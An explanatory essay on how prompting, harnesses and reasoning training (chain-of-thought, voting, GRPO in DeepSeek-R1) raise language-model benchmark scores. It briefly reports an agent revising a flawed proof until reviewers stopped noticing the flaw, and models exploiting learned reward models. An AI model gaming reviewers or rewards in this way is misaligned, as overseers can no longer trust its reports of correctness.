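OpenAI worked deliberately on the product, even if it expected little from it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* describes a small group of engineers, designers and researchers, including Brockman, who took over a room and quickly tried out product ideas. They had their own code repository and computing cluster and worked much like a start-up looking for customers. This effort was also an input, but it doesn't appear in a chart of training compute.

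*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares the launch to those of Netscape Navigator and the iPod. Web browsers existed by 1990 and MP3 players before 2001, but most people discovered the internet through Netscape in 1994, and the iPod did something similar for digital music. The comparison fits ChatGPT because its model family had been on sale since March 2022. However, Netscape and the iPod were also better products than their predecessors, and ChatGPT may have been too.

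### Conversation as an ability that the tests missed

Ye and colleagues tested nine kinds of task, including classifying opinions, finding names in a text and labelling parts of speech. None of them involves a conversation, and OpenAI's customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming. A model could therefore get much better at holding a useful conversation without scoring higher on any of these tests.

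Reliability matters more in conversation than in single answers, because one bad reply can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues lowered LIMA's failure rate in conversation by adding 30 dialogues to its training data. If failures are independent, this raised the chance of getting through five exchanges without one from about 11% to about 90%, which would make the model far more useful in practice. The dialogues added to ChatGPT's training data may have had a similar effect, though probably a smaller one, because text-davinci-003 was a stronger starting point than LIMA. OpenAI's launch post contains no measurements of this kind.

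OpenAI's launch post compares ChatGPT's and InstructGPT's answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and said Columbus was "very excited to be here". ChatGPT's answer pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. Correcting a false assumption makes a model more useful, but a test whose questions contain no false assumptions would not detect this improvement. However, OpenAI chose the example itself, and the post does not say which InstructGPT model it used. If that model was built on GPT-3, some of the improvement may have come from ChatGPT's newer base model.

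Another sample in the same post shows both the gain and its limits. A user pastes in code and asks how to fix it, and ChatGPT asks for more detail. When the user replies that an error "never surfaces", ChatGPT connects this with the code from the first message. It then suggests that the trouble may be a communication channel that the program never closes, even though the second statement of the pasted code closes it.

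OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT also sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that it could claim not to know an answer that it gave correctly when the user rephrased the question. It also tended to guess what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. Ye and colleagues found a similar lack of reliability when they changed laptop reviews to reverse the opinion of the feature being asked about. Accuracy fell from 86% to 50% for gpt-3.5-turbo and from 85% to 54% for the older text-davinci-001, so two years of tuning had not made the models noticeably harder to confuse in this way.

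The best evidence that chat tuning itself had value may come from developers, who write their own software and so don't need a chat website. OpenAI later decided to retire text-davinci-003 and its other older completion models starting in January 2024, and said it would focus future improvements on its chat API. That suggests developers found the chat models at least good enough to build on. But price also gave them a reason to switch, since gpt-3.5-turbo cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003.

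## How much can prompts, tools and software add to an unchanged model?

ChatGPT combined a newer base model, new tuning and a new interface, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Researchers can more easily isolate the effect of a prompt or harness, because they can change it while keeping the weights the same. If the model changes too, either change could explain a difference in scores.

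### Asking for the steps

Researchers often put a few solved examples before the question in a prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to each solution. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered that 27 apples were left when the solved example gave only an answer, but when the example included its steps, the model wrote out its own and reached the correct answer, 9.

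A network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem before it writes the first digit. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can read them back and build on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
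|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out reasoning steps, because their reasoning was fluent but made no sense. PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion parameters, although Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since LaMDA gained less at 137 billion parameters than PaLM did at 62 billion.

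The last row suggests that pretraining on text and code was enough to produce the ability, since the untuned code-davinci-002 gained more than text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned successor.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning itself made the difference. The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens without any reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both scores are about the same as when it gave only the answer. However, the row of dots was only as long as the equation for the problem, so the test doesn't rule out that the larger number of tokens in a full chain of thought helps somewhat.

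In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples. They wrote "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model reason, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With text-davinci-002, this raised the GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Giving the model eight solved examples that left out the reasoning steps raised the MultiArith score to only 33.8%. As in the earlier experiments, the method did not work with small models.

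The wording mattered a great deal, and only phrases that encouraged reasoning helped. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!".

Some apparent gains came from a poor baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with the step-by-step prompt. But Kojima and colleagues also got 54.3% without reasoning by changing the end of the prompt to "The answer is". Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflected answers in the wrong format. The GSM8K gain was almost the same with either ending.

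A failed prompt is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Two of Wei's collaborators tried and failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

Asking for steps should help reasoning models less, because their developers have already trained them to write long chains of thought without being asked.

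### Taking a vote

A model that chooses its words with some randomness may reach different answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed drawing several chains of thought and keeping the most common final answer. For N chains ending in answers y₁ to y_N, the method chooses the answer y that maximises

votes(y) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

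where 1[yᵢ = y] is one if chain i ended in y and zero otherwise.

When a model answers the same question many times, its most common answer can be right even if most of its answers are wrong. Suppose it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. In 40 attempts, the correct answer appears about 12 times and each wrong one about 4 times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that taking the most common answer from 40 reasoning chains raised the GSM8K score of the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

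Kojima and colleagues combined voting with their prompt. The same PaLM model scored 12.5% when it answered directly, 43.0% when it reasoned step by step, and 70.1% when they added voting. The weights never changed and the prompt contained no solved problems, so the first score greatly understated what the model could do.

According to the guide, accuracy keeps rising with more chains, although the gains diminish after about 40. This cannot hold for every problem. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting can therefore only solve problems where the correct answer is the model's most common one. It also multiplies inference compute by the number of chains.

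### Harnesses for programming

Software problems leave more room for a harness to help, because a programmer has to find the right files, make changes and run the code. SWE-bench gives a model a code repository and a description of a real fault, then runs tests on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, with an early retrieval-based harness, which looked up relevant text and added it to the prompt. With a harness called CodeR, it solved 28.3%.

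This tenfold range runs from the worst to the best entry on a public leaderboard, and the developers may have refined their harnesses on similar problems. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-4 only in the retrieval harness would have concluded that it could hardly repair software.

Flaws in the benchmark also hid some of the models' ability. OpenAI had 93 software developers check the problems and removed those with unclear descriptions or tests that might reject a correct repair. GPT-4o then solved 33.2% of the remaining problems, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

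Harnesses seem to have mattered less on this benchmark as models improved. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that an agent written in 100 lines of Python had reached 65% on the checked problems, about twice GPT-4o's best result a year earlier. Because the agent was so simple, most of the improvement probably came from newer models. Similarly, in the *Beyond the Model* comparison, a fuller harness helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

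Epoch AI nevertheless considers the harness as important as the model's raw capabilities for scores on SWE-bench Verified. That is plausible if the comparison includes harnesses as weak as GPT-4's retrieval system, but less so if all the harnesses let a model search files and run code. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026, so changes in scores across that date may partly reflect the new harness rather than better models. SWE-bench avoids this problem in a separate ranking, where every model runs in the same minimal agent with only a command line.

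### The ARC-AGI-3 gap

A harness can also lower a model's score by taking away something the model relies on. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, in the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses respectively, came from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize also published scores and costs for each setting, which allow a closer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, approximate cost | Provider Adapter, approximate cost |
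|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At the same effort setting, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may partly explain why Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Voting improves accuracy by using more computation, but Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter while using less. On games it solved at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

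OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the likely reason, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

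OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to use compaction instead of deleting old messages. Compaction summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The scores measure how efficiently a player completes the games, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large gap too.

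ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. It now publishes both results and labels the harness used for each.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be very misleading. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra was still far ahead in the Standard harness, but part of the reported jump came from the change of harness. The claim that Astra plays more efficiently than people is also based on Provider Adapter results, in which it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

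However, an identical interface may favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve that reasoning. A harness that discards it may handicap these models more than models trained differently. The Standard score is suitable for ranking models under fixed conditions, but the Provider Adapter score is a better estimate of what Astra's weights can do.

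### The AI co-mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician shows how much a more elaborate harness can add to standard Gemini models without special training. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a research question among several lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the results, sharing files as they go.

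Epoch AI tested a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians designed as short research projects. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, so the system's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. It solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed on two that at least one other system had solved.

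The 29-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it isn't purely the effect of better organisation. Epoch AI's usual harness, which provides Python, limits how many tokens a model can use. The co-mathematician had no such limit and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. It could also use Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system, for proofs. A cleaner comparison would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget, perhaps for many independent attempts and a vote, and would leave Deep Think out.

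### Does the harness reveal the ability or supply it?

The sentence "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so when it helps a model solve a problem, the arithmetic must come from the weights. Wei and colleagues instead added arithmetic from outside the model, using a calculator to recompute the equations in the models' written steps. On ASDiv, a varied set of arithmetic problems, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 16.9% to 34.3%. The largest PaLM went from 73.9% to 72.6%, because it already had the skill that the calculator supplied to UL2. On GSM8K, written steps alone added 39 points for PaLM and almost nothing for UL2.

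A harness can even contain the solution to a particular task. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness engineered for specific public games. People had built their knowledge of the first game into the software, which didn't help with the second. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Keeping a model's reasoning is acceptable under this rule because the record adds no outside knowledge of the game.

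Many useful tools fall between these cases. In one of Google's internal test problems, about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the core of the question into a logic problem and gave it to an existing solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, working alone, tried to find a theoretical solution, which was much harder. The solver did the searching, but Gemini had to identify this approach and make several difficult changes to put the question in that form. In another problem, the model chose which theorem to use, and the system looked up its exact statement in the literature.

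Astra did more of the work itself in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where ARC Prize let it write programs and gave it a place to run them. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize still describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

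Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its toolkit, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores cover the same games. Even if they do, the standard test may have hidden most of Opus 5's ability, or the toolkit may have supplied much of what the model lacked. Running a much weaker model with the same toolkit would help to decide between these explanations, because the weaker model should also do well if the toolkit supplies most of the ability.

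Having a model review its own work can help it use ability it already has, but only up to a point. In a combinatorics problem, the co-mathematician's reviewing agents found logical errors, which the system then corrected. Zheng and colleagues also saw rarer cases in which an agent couldn't repair a flawed proof and kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. If neither the writing agent nor the reviewers can recognise a mistake, more rounds of review won't produce a correct proof and may make the wrong one more convincing.

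## How did reasoning training raise scores on an existing base model?

Reasoning training changes a model's weights so that it writes longer and more reliable reasoning without being asked. A prompt can also get a model to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't make the model better at reasoning. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning training famous in September 2024, but researchers had already built separate models to check solutions and trained models on successful solutions the models had written themselves.

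### Learning from successful attempts

Few datasets contain worked reasoning, and paying people to write it is expensive. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had the model write the reasoning itself, starting from questions and final answers alone. *EpiCaR* (2026) divides each round of the method into four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
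2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers reveal the correct answer as a hint and have the model write reasoning that leads to it.
4. They fine-tune the model on the reasoning from steps 2 and 3, then start again.

Without the third step, the model would train only on questions it could already answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that the method improved both symbolic and natural-language reasoning, but the starting model had to do better than chance. GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck. *EpiCaR* reports that the method often makes a model worse at judging how likely it is to be right.

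A model can reach the right answer by luck, so it helps to check the reasoning as well as the result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution as right or wrong, while process supervision labels every step. The researchers drew up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels. A larger reward model supplied the step labels.

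Process supervision did significantly better at every amount of data. Checking only the final answer did worst, although the researchers caution that their math problems may exaggerate its weakness. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that step-by-step reward models scored 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### o1 against GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with the general-purpose model GPT-4o but doesn't name o1's base model. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o o1's likely predecessor. If o1 had a newer base model, some of its advantage over GPT-4o came from pretraining.

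The table shows the published results, including those of o1-preview, the early version OpenAI released that day. The percentages are for a single attempt at each problem. AIME is a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and Codeforces hosts programming contests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
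| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest on problems that take many steps to solve. On GPQA, o1 gained 33 points in physics but fewer than 8 in biology, perhaps because the biology questions depend more on recalling facts. MMLU left little room for improvement, since GPT-4o already scored 88%.

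OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum inference compute, so the comparison combines the effects of new weights and longer answers. Drawing more answers from GPT-4o would not have closed the gap, since taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score only to 13.4%, compared with 83.3% for o1. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 of o1's answers, o1's score reached 93%, so a model that judges solutions was still useful after reasoning training.

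Choosing which answers to submit also mattered in programming. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when the system selected which programs to submit, but would have averaged 156 if they had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, even without a selection method. The model could evidently write many correct programs that it could not reliably distinguish from its incorrect ones.

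OpenAI also published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one showing it rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other with the compute spent on each answer. OpenAI describes both improvements as smooth. The compute axes are logarithmic, so where accuracy rises steadily on the plots, each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Still, developers now had two ways to keep improving a model without a larger pretraining run.

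### How GRPO trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI did not publish its training algorithm, but DeepSeek published both the method and the base model for its reasoning model R1-Zero, which makes the mechanism easier to study. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped fine-tuning on human demonstrations because it suspected they would limit the kinds of reasoning the model tried.

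A short template had the model write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. In every training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. The model received an accuracy reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted format reward for using the markers properly.

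DeepSeek also tried reward models that score each reasoning step, but dropped them from this training. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to label steps reliably at scale. The model being trained also exploited flaws in learned reward models, known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have required more resources and made the training more complex.

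DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to a question with one another. If G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

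The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the group, of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio starts at 1. In the example, raising ρ for the correct answer to 1.1 adds 0.173 to that answer's term, and lowering ρ for a wrong answer to 0.9 adds 0.058 to its term. The update makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one update does not increase its term any further.

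The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. Dᵢ is zero when the two models give answer i the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. InstructGPT's training penalised distance from a fixed starting point, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from its base over a long training run.

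The advantage also depends on how hard the question is for the model. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets only 0.58 and the incorrect one gets −1.73. A correct answer to a hard question therefore changes the weights more than a correct answer to an easy one.

If all four answers are wrong, all four rewards are 0, which is also their mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programs typically add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the model gets no signal about which reasoning to prefer. The same happens if all four answers are correct. The model can still learn the format from a group of wrong answers if only some of them use the markers, but it learns nothing about solving the problem.

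Larger groups help only up to a point. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer, but fewer than 0.2% will if it succeeds once in ten thousand. Training therefore has to begin with problems that the base model sometimes solves, although learning from them may later help it with harder ones.

This may explain why reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME in DeepSeek's early attempts with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, but size was not the only factor. DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B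 came out before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included o1's answers.

GRPO was probably not essential. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally needs a second network about as large as the model to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult when the model may reverse its conclusion several thousand tokens later. GRPO replaces this network with the group average. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

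### Higher scores and longer answers

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, reports the same figures.

The starting score makes the improvement look larger than it was for users, because it comes from a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, already scored 39.2%. That comparison is also imperfect, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, according to Epoch AI. The effect of reasoning training alone probably lies between the 39-point gain over the chat model and the 62-point gain over the base.

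Old exam questions may also appear in pretraining data. DeepSeek removed matching text but acknowledges that its filter would miss paraphrases. The newer 2025 exam is a better test. R1, the finished model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 12 for o1. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

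R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward did not favour length. Longer reasoning must have led to correct answers more often, so the updates strengthened it. As the model began to check its work and try alternatives, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

Some of this growth depended on the limit on answer length, which DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled. Both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The word "wait" also became much more frequent after about step 8,000, a change that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". The timing suggests that the higher limit contributed to the late jumps, so they are weak evidence that the model suddenly discovered a new way of reasoning.

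Longer answers alone don't explain R1's advantage over ordinary chat models. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek attributes this to separate answers being unable to build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can correct an error partway through an answer. The two models have different base models, though, so pretraining may explain part of the gap.

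### The cost compared with pretraining

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Using R1-Zero's methods to produce the finished R1 brought the total to $294,000. These figures exclude earlier experiments on smaller models.

Pretraining compute, in FLOP, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

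A similar calculation gives a rough upper bound on the compute used for reinforcement learning. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, which would total about 210 billion tokens if every answer had reached the length limit. Each token takes about 2N operations to write, 6N to train on, and another 2N to run through the reference model. The total is about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of pretraining. The true share was probably lower because most answers were far shorter than the limit, although the formula leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require.

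Reasoning training probably took up a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time than when it processes existing text in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% more total training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. OpenAI's curves suggest that using more compute for reasoning training raises scores, so its share may be larger in later models.

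Other models could then learn much of the skill without reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning models. Three quarters of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct solutions, much as STaR does. After this fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

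### Tasks that gained little

R1-Zero scored high in mathematics but was not a good assistant. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and its answers were hard to read. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share its base model. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers.

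| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

On IF-Eval, R1-Zero scored lower than its untuned base model, which got 58.6%. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on readable reasoning, writing and other general tasks. R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 63 points higher on AlpacaEval. Reasoning training had produced most of the gain in math, but ordinary users also needed the kind of tuning that had made GPT-3 helpful.

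DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software repair because running the tests for each attempt takes a long time. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified is due more to this limited training than to the limits of the method.

OpenAI found a similar divide when it asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The raters strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Epoch AI says the improvement was minimal for personal writing and editing. ARC Prize also found that o1's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were modest compared with its results in mathematics and programming contests.

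Writing is harder to train this way because no program can decide whether a story is good. A developer can use a reward model instead, but when DeepSeek did, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

Such failures were the exception on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it tracks. Reasoning models showed little benefit on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. But several did better than GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing, on a test of creative open-ended answers, so ease of checking is an imperfect guide to which tasks will benefit. The share of tasks that don't improve may be higher in everyday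 work, because benchmark designers favour tasks with clear answers, where reasoning training works best.

### Reasoning training in 2026

By 2026, reasoning had become an adjustable part of frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra, which also use it throughout long tasks. Long tasks make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole answer, so it reinforces a careless step in a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers have extended step-by-step reward models to agents. It is often unclear whether a single action was right, so these models have to estimate its value from the task's outcome. The paper warns that learned judges bring back the weakness DeepSeek tried to avoid, since a model can learn to exploit them. It proposes having a program check each step whose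 form allows it.

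## How much pretraining would have bought the same gains?

Reasoning training put DeepSeek's R1-Zero 39 points above the company's ordinary chat model on a mathematics exam, and raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. These gains are hard to compare because a point on one test may be much harder to gain than one on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

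### From a score to an amount of compute

The calculation starts with a family of models that lack the technique and differ in pretraining compute. An analyst plots their scores against the logarithm of compute and fits a curve, P = f(C). The analyst then takes a model pretrained with compute C, applies the technique and measures the improved score, P\*. The curve shows how much compute, C′, an ordinary model would need to reach P\*, and the gain is

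CEG = C′ / C = f⁻¹(P\*) / C

Scores stay between 0% and 100%, so an S-shaped curve usually fits them better than a straight line. A common choice is the logistic curve, in which the log-odds of the score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), follow a straight line. The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and about 1 at 73%.

Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that takes a model from 50% to 73% is then worth a tenfold increase. If the log-odds rise only half as fast, ordinary models need a hundredfold increase to gain the same 23 points. In general, if the technique raises the log-odds by Δ and the slope is s per tenfold increase in compute,

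CEG = 10^(Δ / s)

The slope is in the exponent, so a modest error in fitting the curve produces a large error in the estimate of equivalent pretraining. The table shows the gain for a model that starts at 50%.

| Score with the technique | CEG if s = 1 | CEG if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 160 | 25,000 |
| 99% | 39,000 | 1.5 billion |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value |

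When scores are close to 100%, the estimate depends on a few questions. On a test with 200 questions and a slope of 1, going from 198 correct answers to 199 multiplies the CEG by five. The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score has no equivalent in compute. Very large CEGs also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI points out that there is too little text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than the one behind Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025.

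### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The headline of Davidson and colleagues' own summary is that some of these offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. The body of the summary gives a typical range of 5 to 30, and the most expensive technique took about 10% as much compute as pretraining. These examples come from the full paper:

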